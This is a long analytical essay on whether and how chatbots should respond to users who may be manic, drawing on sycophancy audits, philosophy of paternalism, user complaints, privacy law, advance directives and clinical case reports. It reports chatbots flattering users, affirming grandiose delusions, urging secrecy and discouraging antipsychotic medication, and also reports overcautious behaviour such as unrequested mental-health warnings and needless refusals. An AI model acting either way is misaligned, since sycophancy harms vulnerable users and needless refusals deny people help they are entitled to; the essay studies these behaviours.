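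Opus 4.5 did much better in conversations that began from scratch. When one Claude model played a user over dozens of exchanges and another graded the replies, all three 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. So a model may rarely start flattering a user but still have trouble stopping once it has. This matters for mania because an episode can build over days, and the chatbot may have agreed with the user many times before the signs are clear.

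### Newer results from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a similar trade-off. In about 4,100 sessions per model, an investigator model probed the model under test in simulated scenarios and a judge model scored its behavior. Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, was less sycophantic overall than earlier models. But it did worse than Mythos 5 on warmth and on Anthropic's "wet blanket" measure of an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone. Results from two models don't establish a general rule, and developers may still find ways to train for both honesty and warmth.

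Anthropic scored encouragement of delusions separately, defining it as extreme sycophancy that involves a broader disconnection from reality. This was not one of the measures of misleading users that Anthropic singles out for improvement, and on the rest it describes Mythos 5.1 as broadly similar to other recent models. Anthropic concedes that the audit has limited coverage of very long interactions. Its policy reviewers, who read other test conversations, also found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Anthropic tries to counter this in Claude's apps by appending reminders to messages in long conversations.

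The system prompt can make a large difference. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 60% of extended test conversations about suicide and self-harm without the prompt and 94% with it, with margins of error of 14 and 7 points. This suggests that written instructions can correct much of what training leaves undone. These results don't show that the instruction on mania works equally well. The mental health section of the card covers only self-harm and disordered eating, as does the one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in May. Anthropic could run the same comparison for mania, which would be more useful than another general sycophancy score.

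### Someone about to spend their savings

Honest replies may not be enough when a person is about to do something they can't undo. A manic user who asks how to empty a retirement account by Friday has made no claim for the chatbot to check, and the honest answer is a list of steps. On financial questions, Anthropic tells Claude to give people the facts they need for an informed decision and to avoid confident recommendations. That should keep Claude from urging the user on, but a manic user may not weigh those facts. The Opus 5 prompt also instructs Claude to put a person's wellbeing ahead of the task when they are in crisis or expressing distress, but someone who is thrilled about a purchase may show no sign of either.

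Defenders of the middle view can reply that concern should depend on the size of the decision. An AI can reasonably ask anyone who plans to move all their money in a day what happens if the plan fails, and suggest waiting two days or keeping back a year's rent. The same question might save a healthy person whom a scammer is rushing, or a founder who hasn't noticed the tax penalty. A bank clerk could ask it without forming any opinion about the customer's health.

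The question has to suit healthy people because, by a rough estimate, they would make most of these requests. If about 1,100 people per million are manic, as estimated earlier, and they are fifty times as likely as anyone else to make such a request, only about 5% of the people asking would be manic. The figure of fifty is invented and probably too high. Suggesting a two-day wait would barely inconvenience the other 95%, whereas refusing to explain the withdrawal would hinder them in managing their own money.

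The middle view can therefore justify questions, warnings and suggested delays before a large, irreversible decision, but it can't justify refusing to help, because the chatbot would then have to refuse everyone. A user in full mania may dismiss the question and ask for the steps again. Defenders of the middle view must then let the chatbot give the steps or let it act on a judgment about that user's state.

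## The case for leaving adults alone unless they have asked for help

The third view is that the chatbot should give that user the steps, because the money is theirs, the question is lawful, and a company that knows them only through typed messages has no standing to decide that they are unwell. Supporters of this view accept that manic people come to harm, but they object to a company looking for illness in people who came for help with a spreadsheet.

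People who hold this view argue first that adults have the right to run their own lives, even badly. People quit secure jobs, join religious orders and put their savings into restaurants, and many of them stand by those choices years later. They also object on privacy grounds. A company that scores messages for mania creates a new piece of information about the user, who never disclosed it and may not know it exists. A hacker or the other side in a custody case might one day obtain it.

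Stigma most affects people who already have a diagnosis. When a woman with bipolar disorder falls in love or wins a promotion, her relatives may ask whether she is taking her tablets. If her chatbot asks too, she has one fewer place where she can be happy without it being treated as a possible symptom.

### Soft and hard paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* suggests that an act is paternalistic if it limits a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only motive is a belief that it will benefit them. By that definition, much of what a chatbot might do isn't paternalistic. For example, a user can ignore a question about sleep. Refusing to explain a bank transfer comes closer, and phoning the user's brother is clearly paternalistic.

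The American philosopher Joel Feinberg drew the distinction between hard and soft paternalism that most of this debate uses. He was writing about criminal law, but the distinction applies more widely. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that hard paternalism protects competent adults even from choices they make voluntarily, while soft paternalism interferes only with choices that are not voluntary enough. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism because he believed a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else", even when he is rash with it.

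A choice can fall short of fully voluntary because someone forced it, because it rests on a factual mistake or faulty reasoning, or because the person was too emotional to think clearly or didn't think for long. Many ordinary decisions fail on at least one of these counts, so Feinberg required only that a choice be voluntary enough, with a stricter standard when the possible harm is larger and harder to undo. A manic person's plan to sign away a house could fail on most counts and would face a strict standard, while the same person's plan to stay up and paint the kitchen should pass.

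### Checking competence when competence is in doubt

John Stuart Mill's example of the damaged bridge illustrates soft paternalism. A man is about to walk onto the bridge, and a bystander cannot warn him because he doesn't speak the man's language. A soft paternalist would hold the man back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the bystander must let him go. A chatbot following this procedure would ask the user about the withdrawal, explain the risk and then give the steps.

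The man's answer settles the matter on the bridge, but a manic user's answer may not, because the illness that distorts the plan can also distort the answer. Someone who writes "I've never thought more clearly" may be right, or may be on a fourth night without sleep. If the chatbot accepts every such answer, its check protects only people who already have doubts, but if it treats a denial as a symptom, a healthy user has no way to pass the check.

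In English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make a given decision until someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity. A chatbot that has only one person's typed account could hardly meet that standard. Suspected mania therefore seems to justify only the first part of Mill's procedure, a short pause to ask and inform. Blocking the choice would require good evidence that the person is incompetent.

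Arneson himself calls an absolute ban on paternalism "fanaticism", because sometimes the person's good is at great risk and the interference barely restricts them. A compulsory two-day wait before a chatbot explains a withdrawal is harder to defend on these grounds than it might seem, because most of the people asking would probably not be manic, and nobody would have reason to question their competence.

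Arneson also doubts Feinberg's claim that nonvoluntary choices are as foreign to a person as someone else's choices. A person's settled character may include a taste for impetuous decisions. This makes it harder to separate the manic plan from the "real" person, and some people with bipolar disorder reject that separation.

### Complaints about Claude and ChatGPT

AI companies have already irritated many users with unrequested concern. In 2025, Anthropic was adding instructions to long conversations for Claude to skip praise, point out flaws in users' theories and watch for signs of mania or psychosis. The instructions became known as the long conversation reminder, and some users could read them in Claude's displayed reasoning.

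Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, compares experiencing Claude's long conversation reminder to hearing a restaurant manager tell the waiter, over an intercom, to stop being friendly to your table and watch you for signs of trouble. Fitzgerald says the reminder appeared whatever the conversation was about, and Claude turned from a collaborator into a suspicious critic. Fitzgerald also quotes a user whose long chats all ended in discussions of the reminder itself. Codependent AI's *The Truth About Long Conversation Reminders*, a post on a personal site, calls Claude's standing instruction to stay alert for mental health problems reasonable in principle but devastating when Claude applies it without context.

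Fitzgerald wants safety measures to be invisible, but also wants users to consent to them and be able to opt out. These demands conflict because users can't consent to measures the company hides from them. Anyone who cares about autonomy should choose consent over invisibility.

In a gentler case, Claude advised users to sleep. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) found hundreds of people on Reddit describing this. Some thought it considerate, while others were annoyed, partly because Claude often had the time wrong. One user said it regularly told them to go to bed at about 8:30 in the morning. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behavior a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix. *Anthropic Explains Why AI Bot Claude Tells Users To Go To Sleep* (Freiberger) also reports that he finds Claude "too coddling at times". The cause is uncertain,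 but outside experts suggested that Claude was repeating phrases from its training data, following hidden instructions or winding up a conversation that had nearly filled its working memory.

A conversational AI that keeps telling users to "get some rest" when they don't need it could do some harm, because they will probably ignore the advice when it matters.

Users also complained about ChatGPT switching sensitive conversations to a safer model. The switch happened message by message, according to a September 2025 statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder pointed out that users could learn of it only by asking. One subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose a model to suit their own tolerance for risk.

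When OpenAI later held a question-and-answer session on Reddit about GPT-5.1, The Decoder counted more than 1,200 comments, most of them critical. People said that venting about work or describing a fight in a Dungeons & Dragons game had triggered the switch. Some neurodivergent users, who relied on ChatGPT to organize their thoughts, said it had become harder to use. One accused the company of discriminating against mentally ill customers.

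OpenAI concedes part of this in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which says the previous model could make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions" and promises fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." Users had complained that such phrases made them feel "infantilized", according to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, and some had canceled their subscriptions. The new model still scored well on OpenAI's test of mental health conversations, so the soothing phrases were evidently not essential to following OpenAI's policy.

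These complaints don't show how many conversations contained unwanted concern, or how many people the same behavior helped. The Decoder also cautions that the Reddit users were unusually engaged and technically skilled, whereas OpenAI built its router for the much larger group of people who never use the model menu.

### What unwanted help does to people

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a chatbot refuses to engage with someone seeking mental health support or redirects them elsewhere. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

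One man had been chatting about how alcohol tired him more as he aged. The chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice and told him to speak to a doctor. He felt it treated him as stupid, and he began to wonder what the company might do with what he had written, because "they don't seem to be on your side anymore". A woman who used ChatGPT partly as a spiritual guide asked about ritual uses of a prayer and was told, "I can't break curses for you." She found such replies insulting and blamed Western assumptions about religion. Her case is relevant to grandiosity because a system that looks for claims of a divine mission will sometimes flag ordinary faith.

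Another man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it had done "the right thing". A disabled woman was much warier of crisis lines because she feared that a call could bring the police to her door.

The survey results were less dramatic than the interviews. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users rated the refusals 3.64 on average and professionals rated them 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Across both groups, people expected the long-term effects to be better than the immediate ones. Most of the cases they rated came from news stories and Reddit, which tend to record bad experiences.

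The study is useful evidence about unwanted help, but it doesn't measure the effect of wrongly suggesting that someone is manic. That would probably hurt more than a needless referral to a doctor, because it casts doubt on the person's judgment about everything else. The study also doesn't measure whether people tell a chatbot less once they think it is watching them. The man who worried about his data had a reason to hold back. If people did hold back, it would hurt detection as well as privacy, because those with the most to hide would do so first.

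To reduce the harm, several users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing. The disabled woman preferred a blunt refusal to a subtle change of subject, because she could at least tell that something had triggered it. Participants with mental health disorders in *A Conditional Companion* (2026) also worried about privacy, but they consistently asked for stronger safeguards and clear routes to further help. They opposed bans on using chatbots for mental health. The people the third view aims to protect may therefore want more intervention than its supporters assume.

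### Samaritans Radar

The best-known precedent is Samaritans Radar, a free Twitter app that lasted nine days. Samaritans, a British charity that runs a crisis helpline, launched it on October 29, 2014 to help prevent suicide. Anyone could sign up to have the app search the accounts they followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "need someone to talk to". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber links to the tweet and to guidance on offering support.

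Samaritans didn't notify the people whose tweets its Radar app searched or ask for their consent. Many who used Twitter to talk about their mental health objected. They feared that people would censor their own tweets and so lose a source of support. A petition reported in the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* warned that stalkers and bullies could use the alerts to find their targets at their lowest. Samaritans suspended the app on November 7, apologized a week later, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

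The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote to the charity that December. Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces the letter. Samaritans had argued that the tweets were public, so privacy was not an issue. The regulator disagreed, because people would give an alert from a respected charity more weight than the original tweet. It also considered accuracy part of fairness, and questioned whether Radar could treat people's data fairly if, as the media had reported, only 4% of its alerts were genuine. It concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the law, though it knew of no complaint that anyone had suffered damage.

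Unlike Radar, a chatbot reads messages that users write to it and expect it to read. It can ask a user about sleep without revealing anything to anyone else. The Radar precedent counts most strongly against alerts to relatives, and against scores that a company keeps without the user's knowledge. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature avoids much of the problem because users set it up themselves.

### What the law limits

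The law has changed since Radar and now explicitly covers some inferences about health. But the main rules were written for different purposes, and none directly addresses a general chatbot that infers that a user may be manic.

| Law | What it covers | Likely effect on a chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Health data, and data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, under a 2022 ruling by the EU's highest court | Scoring users for mania probably requires explicit consent or another narrow exception |
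| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | Health care providers, insurers and their contractors | Usually none for a consumer chatbot |
| Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) | Consumer health data, including what a company infers with algorithms | Consent, unless the service the user requested needs the data |
| US and EU medical device rules | Software whose maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease | Strict duties for a product sold as a detector of mania, probably none for a general chatbot |
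| Illinois's law on AI in therapy (2025) | Therapy offered to the public, and licensed professionals' use of AI | No therapy by AI alone |

The data laws affect scanning and record-keeping much more than a considerate reply. Consent is especially hard to get for scanning all users, because the people with the least insight into their condition have the least reason to agree. The European regulation allows a company to use health data to protect the life of someone who cannot consent, but that exception fits emergencies better than routine scanning. A company could also argue that a safe reply is part of the service the user requested. This argument is stronger for a model that detects signs while writing a reply than for a classifier that records a score on the user's account.

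Whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends and claims, which gives a company a reason to describe its mania classifier as a general safety feature. The company then doesn't have to prove to a medical regulator how often the classifier is right, which a wrongly flagged user would want to know.

Illinois's law on AI therapy probably allows a chatbot to suggest that a user who sounds manic call a doctor. The law prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. It also forbids licensed professionals to let AI detect clients' emotions or mental states, but that clause doesn't apply to a company whose chatbot notices signs of mania in a user. Telling the user that they are manic is riskier, because the law defines therapy broadly enough to include services that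 diagnose a mental health condition.

### Plans written in advance

A constructive version of the third view would let people who know they are prone to mania decide for themselves what a chatbot should do. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin and colleagues) proposes adding personal instructions and advance statements to the care of people with psychotic disorders. Patients would write the instructions while well, ideally with a clinician. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), the plan might list the themes of past delusions and the person's early warning signs, and give "permission for the AI to gently intervene" if they return. It might also include a message from the patient to their future self.

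A teacher with bipolar disorder might write: "If I mention sleeping under five hours two nights running, or bring up the foundation, remind me of what happened in March. Don't help me move more than $500 that week. Offer to draft a text to my sister." The chatbot then has a description of her particular warning signs, which it would otherwise lack, along with wording she chose and a contact who has agreed to help. The plan is sensitive, but she knows that it exists and what is in it.

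She could still delete it at 4 a.m. A company could prevent that by letting her choose to have any deletion take effect three days later. This would resemble a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, in which patients consent in advance to treatment that they may refuse when ill. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that patients cannot revoke such a directive in the circumstances for which they wrote it, and that Dutch law provides for these directives. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, argue that for someone who knows how mania will harm them, letting trusted people enforce treatment can seem the most rational choice.

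In Arneson's account of Feinberg's theory, a person's authority over their own life includes the power to make commitments that bind them later, but it does not allow someone else to interfere because the person will be grateful afterwards. So a company may hold back the bank instructions if the teacher asked it to in January, but not because it predicts that she will thank it in June.

Many people with bipolar disorder support self-binding directives, in which a person asks in advance to be treated during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyzed written answers from 565 people on the mailing list of a British charity. Of these, 82% endorsed the directives and 12% rejected them. Most supporters said their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. One wrote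 that "it is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon". Among the 65 who rejected the idea, 26 thought their thinking during illness was valid, and the same number raised harms such as a loss of rights. Supporters were more likely than opponents to have been detained in hospital (36% compared with 25%).

The survey had a response rate of under 6%, and respondents were first told that some people think such statements are a good idea, so 82% is probably too high for people with bipolar disorder in general. The question was also about care during an episode, and someone might trust a psychiatrist with this power but not OpenAI.

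In the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?* found that 88% wanted to plan ahead for losing capacity but 64% had not done so. Formal statements requesting particular treatment are rarer still. Two surveys in *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar* found that only 11% and 17% of people with bipolar disorder had made one.

The best evidence that plans help comes from a French trial, *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022). The researchers randomly assigned 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I or schizoaffective disorder to usual care or to an offer of help with writing a plan. The helpers were peer workers, people with mental health histories of their own. Over the next year, 27.0% of those offered help were compulsorily admitted to hospital, compared with 39.9% of those given usual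 care. The share admitted for any reason did not differ significantly between the groups.

The written plans may not explain the whole effect. Only 55% of the people offered help completed one, and clinicians followed a plan in a crisis for just 22 people, fewer than the 26-person difference between the groups. Talking to a peer worker, or thinking through one's own warning signs, may also have helped. A user who fills in a chatbot plan alone would not have a peer worker to talk to.

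Other evidence on advance statements is mixed. Two meta-analyses summarized in *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* found that the statements cut involuntary admissions by about a quarter. But in *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, nine controlled studies found that assisted planning had no significant effect on hospital admissions in general, and only two found a benefit. *Advance decision-making in mental health* notes that reviewers have drawn different conclusions from the same trials. Nomura and Kanou (2026), in *Preference-based crisis care is an infrastructure problem*, argue that some trials never checked whether the plans were properly delivered, and that success depends on whether people get help writing their plans, how specific the plans are and how easy they are to access in a crisis. A chatbot could improve access, since the plan would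 already be in the conversation when the trouble began, but none of these studies tested that.

### People in a first episode

A plan can't help someone who has never had reason to write one. Everyone in the French trial had been hospitalized against their will within the previous year, and everyone in the British survey had a diagnosis. A student in a first manic episode has no list of warning signs and no earlier episode to remember. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* notes that delusions involving chatbots have also appeared in people with no psychiatric history. Even people who have had several episodes may not write a plan, since few of Regeer and colleagues' respondents recognized their own episodes.

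This is the main weakness of the third view, because the people it leaves alone include those with the least warning and the least protection. Its defenders could propose that the company ask everyone who opens an account whether they would want the chatbot to speak up if they seemed to be sleeping very little and making drastic plans. Most people would probably skip the question, as they do most sign-up questions, so the company would still need a default.

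One way to choose the default is to ask what people would agree to if they knew the risks, an approach the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls contractualism. The encyclopedia suggests that people who know they are prone to depression might agree to be briefly stopped from killing themselves so that someone can find out whether they are ill. Many of them might also accept a chatbot asking about their sleep or warning them that a money transfer can't be reversed, but far fewer would agree to be scored in secret or to have it call their mother.

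Imagined consent is weaker than actual consent, so users should be able to switch the default off. Some will do so while manic. A company could reduce that risk by delaying the change by a few days, but healthy users who want to be left alone would also have to wait.

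## Do chatbots make mania worse?

What a company owes its manic users depends partly on whether its chatbot feeds their episodes or only records episodes that were coming anyway.

A chatbot could contribute to an episode in several ways. According to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors sort cases by whether the chatbot set off new symptoms (a catalyst), worsened existing ones (an amplifier), helped build the delusion (a co-author) or was what the delusion was about (its object). Torous says that what doctors see in emergency departments and clinics "seems very different" from what worries the press.

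### Four cases

In 2025, a Danish student in his twenties was finishing his master's thesis. Neither he nor anyone in his family had had a serious mental illness. A close relative was dying, both his parents had just learned they were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. About three months before he went into hospital, he uploaded around 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He felt that ChatGPT knew him, and he began writing to it much more.

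Over the next four weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT told him his ideas were groundbreaking, connected them to events in the news and urged him to keep them from people who didn't understand him. About eight weeks before his admission, his family noticed that he was elated and unusually talkative. He later wandered the grounds of parliament for two days until the security service asked him to leave. His family took him to the emergency department the day he contacted several prominent politicians.

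He mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived, but the staff didn't pursue it. He agreed to enter a closed ward, then tried to leave, and the doctors detained him. He kept writing to ChatGPT from the ward, and it kept confirming his beliefs. He went home on the fifth day and never took the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. Seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full time. His psychiatrist read the chat log only several months after he left hospital, and saw from it how grandiose he had been. The final diagnosis was a manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

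The man is convinced that this would never have happened without ChatGPT, and the psychiatrists who wrote up his case agree. His heavy use began about a month before his family noticed a change, which gives them some support. But early mania could have led him to upload 200 pages of diary, and he was also under severe strain. Lost sleep, an obvious way for a chatbot to cause mania, probably explains little of his case. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep on most nights, although his family thought he was sleeping less on one trip.

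In the second case, drugs are the more likely cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He then slept about five hours in six nights. During that week he talked at length with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and later gave his doctors a transcript.

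ChatGPT told him that his brain wasn't fried but "finally unboxed". When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it answered that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness right now". When he asked what mania was, it explained that manic people usually lose insight and suggested that his asking was a good sign. It also gave some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

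In the emergency department he refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and cited a chatbot's advice. In the transcript, ChatGPT discourages him from taking it. Doctors detained him, he accepted olanzapine on admission, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Shah and Morrin call the chatbot's contribution to the episode speculative. But the refusal would be a harm even if the drugs caused the whole episode, and it is one of the clearest harms in these cases because the patient himself gave the chatbot's advice as a reason for it.

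Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin are better known, but the medical evidence about them is less clear. In May 2025, Brooks spent about 300 hours over three weeks in a conversation with ChatGPT that began with a question about pi. He repeatedly asked whether he was deluded, and it reassured him. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat for The New York Times saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic. Brooks began to let go of his belief in his discovery when Google's Gemini told him it was almost certainly not real. Delusions rarely give way so easily, so he may have been badly misled rather than ill.

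Irwin had no earlier diagnosis of mental illness. He asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel, and he alleges that it encouraged him instead. Unlike Brooks, he was hospitalized with mania, so his case is closer to the Danish student's. Most public information about his case comes from news reports and his lawsuit, which presents only his side.

### Chat logs and hospital records

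There is still little research on larger groups. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 articles on the subject, only seven of them mainly about delusions or psychosis.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026), the Stanford-led study, gives the most detail about the conversations. It covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of whom belonged to a support group. A language model checked each message against 28 codes, such as whether the user expressed a delusion. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority judgment of human raters about 78% of the time.

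By this measure, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and 37.5% of the chatbot's messages gave grand significance to the user or the conversation. More than 70% of the chatbot's messages were sycophantic in some way, but that total includes replies that merely summarized what the user had said, which a good therapist also does. The 37.5% figure is more relevant to mania.

Conversations tended to go on longer after the chatbot sent a grandiose message. Flattery may have kept people talking, but users who were already excited would both prompt grander replies and have more to say. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that messages about romance and sentience could likewise either promote overuse or result from it. They also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so we can't tell from the study whether chatbots praise other users just as often. They coded messages for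 delusions but not for mania.

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) found that delusional language increased over 34 turns when a model imitated Reddit users who had often posted about delusion-like experiences, and stayed level or fell when it imitated other users. The study has a comparison group, which the chat-log study lacks, but its conversations were simulated.

Psychiatric records cover many more people in much less detail. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist who warned in 2023 that chatbots might cause delusions, led a search of the notes of nearly 54,000 patients in one region of Denmark. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, his team found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients. Fewer than five had mania, hypomania or a mixed state. The team also found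 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that looked constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

The search covered notes written up to June 2025, and staff had not routinely asked patients about chatbots, so the true number is probably higher. The Danish student's experience in the emergency department also suggests this. But a note that a chatbot seemed to make a patient worse shows only that the clinician suspected it. Mentions of harmful use increased over the period, and Østergaard attributes part of this to greater awareness among staff.

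*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) describes a larger study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Researchers examined the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, and classified 28 of them (0.013%) as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The chatbot was an amplifier, worsening existing symptoms, in 64% of these cases and the object of the delusion in 21%. It was rarely a catalyst for new symptoms.

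Of the 28 patients, 61% were in a first episode of psychosis, the group that advance plans are least able to help. The study was limited to one medical center, used a rating system that lacks clinical validation, and did not count people who had mania without psychosis.

The Vanderbilt researchers also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. But the months after the release make up about 57% of the study period, and many more people were using chatbots by then, so this is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it looks.

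### How a feedback loop could work

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) compares these conversations with chatbots to a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in their own patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

The loop begins when a user states an unusual belief and the chatbot endorses it, as a sycophantic chatbot is likely to do. The endorsement sounds confident whether or not it is accurate, so the user becomes more certain and states the belief more strongly in the next message. Because the chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, its next answer starts from the stronger claim.

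*Chatbots and delusions* (Østergaard, 2025) proposes that mania has its own version of this loop, in which mood matters more than false beliefs. The chatbot may reinforce the person's elation and self-esteem, keep up with their racing thoughts, encourage sexual pursuits and keep them from sleeping. Østergaard tried this out by posing as someone who was at least hypomanic. ChatGPT drafted a seductive text message to a waitress and a pitch for a cryptocurrency tied to the movements of the planets. He concedes that he may have steered it toward these responses. A friend who received the same messages would eventually get tired or worried, but a chatbot answers at once at any hour.

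The evidence is better for some steps of the loop than for others. The transcripts leave little doubt that the chatbots of 2024 and 2025 responded to excited users with agreement. On the next step, the effect of the replies on the user, Shah and Morrin cite research in which sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced users' moods. Neither finding is about mania, and a manic person could be more or less susceptible.

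Lost sleep is a plausible part of the loop because it can trigger mania in susceptible people. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists disrupted sleep and compulsive use among the changes that may come before a serious deterioration. But the Danish student seems to have become manic while sleeping fairly normally, so the loop would have to work without lost sleep in some people.

A loop like this can level off before it runs out of control. Suppose each round of praise adds half as much excitement as the one before. The total levels off at twice the original amount, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 2. If each round adds at least as much as the last, the excitement keeps growing. These invented numbers illustrate how the same flattering chatbot could make most users slightly overconfident and carry a few much further. A skeptical friend or a night's sleep might reduce the excitement between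 rounds. When ChatGPT urged the student to keep his ideas secret, it discouraged him from talking to the people most likely to slow him down.

### Other explanations for the same cases

Mania makes people talk and write more, so heavy chatbot use may be a symptom. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors were already treating him for psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. In *You’re Not Crazy*, a medical professional who tried to contact her dead brother through ChatGPT already had a "36-hour sleep deficit" from being on call when the chats began. Someone who read only the chat logs might think that either patient's problems began with the chatbot.

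People with psychosis have also been building new technologies into their delusions for over a century, as Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) note in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. A well-known paper from 1919 described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, expect AI to appear in delusions too, because it is so prominent in public life. The Vanderbilt team found 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot, and another 28 whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use. For the first group, AI may have been only a theme of their delusions.

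Tong and colleagues add that some reported cases may be ordinary mood disorders with psychosis in which the delusions happen to feature AI, and that researchers can't reliably distinguish these from the rest using existing reports. This is a good argument against assuming that chatbots cause every delusion about them. But it doesn't explain away replies that told a user his brain was unboxed or advised him against his medication, which a radio never did.

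Some manic episodes that begin during heavy chatbot use must be coincidences. About 0.6% of people develop bipolar I at some point. If their first manic episodes were spread evenly over 30 years of life, about one person in 5,000 would have one each year. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so about 160,000 of them would have a first manic episode in a year even if it had no effect. If 1% of those people were using it heavily at the time, there would be 1,600 cases a year much like the ones in the news. Such coincidences are more likely among young people. According to Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and psychosis most often begins at those ages.

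The known cases are also a selected sample. The Danish student came forward after reading a newspaper article whose author had looked for Danish cases and found none. Moore and colleagues recruited people who already believed that a chatbot had harmed them. If ChatGPT persuades a manic user to go to bed, the case is unlikely to appear in a lawsuit or a medical journal. Selection can hide harmful cases too, because people who never recognize that they were ill have little reason to complain about a chatbot that agreed with them.

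The evidence that chatbots set off mania in healthy people is weak. It rests on a few cases like the student's, and chance, drugs or early symptoms could each explain why someone became manic while using a chatbot heavily. The evidence that a chatbot can worsen an episode that has already begun is better. In the transcripts, ChatGPT praised delusions and argued against the possibility of illness, and one patient refused treatment partly on its advice. The Vanderbilt researchers also judged that chatbots had mostly worsened existing symptoms. Chatbots probably make some manic episodes worse, but nobody knows how many or by how much.

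If a chatbot worsens a manic episode, the company behind it bears some responsibility, even if the user was already ill, and the first step is to correct the chatbot's replies. People who want adults left to make their own choices also have a reason to support this, since a chatbot that inflates a user's confidence is already interfering with those choices.

### Studies that could separate cause from coincidence

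More case reports would not settle whether chatbots make mania worse, because none could show what would have happened without the chatbot. Østergaard has called for experiments, patient interviews and case reports by clinicians. Of these, only experiments can directly test causation, but some other study designs could rule out particular explanations.

| Design | What researchers would compare | What it could help rule out | Main weakness |
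|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs matched with health records | Whether symptoms appeared before or after heavy use began | Illness that came first | Early symptoms are easy to miss |
| The same patient at different times | Chatbot use before an episode and in earlier months when the patient was well | Lasting differences between people, such as family history | Early mania may itself increase use |
| A change of model | Rates of mania before and after a company makes its chatbot less sycophantic | Users' own reasons for chatting more at a given time | Other things may change in the same month |
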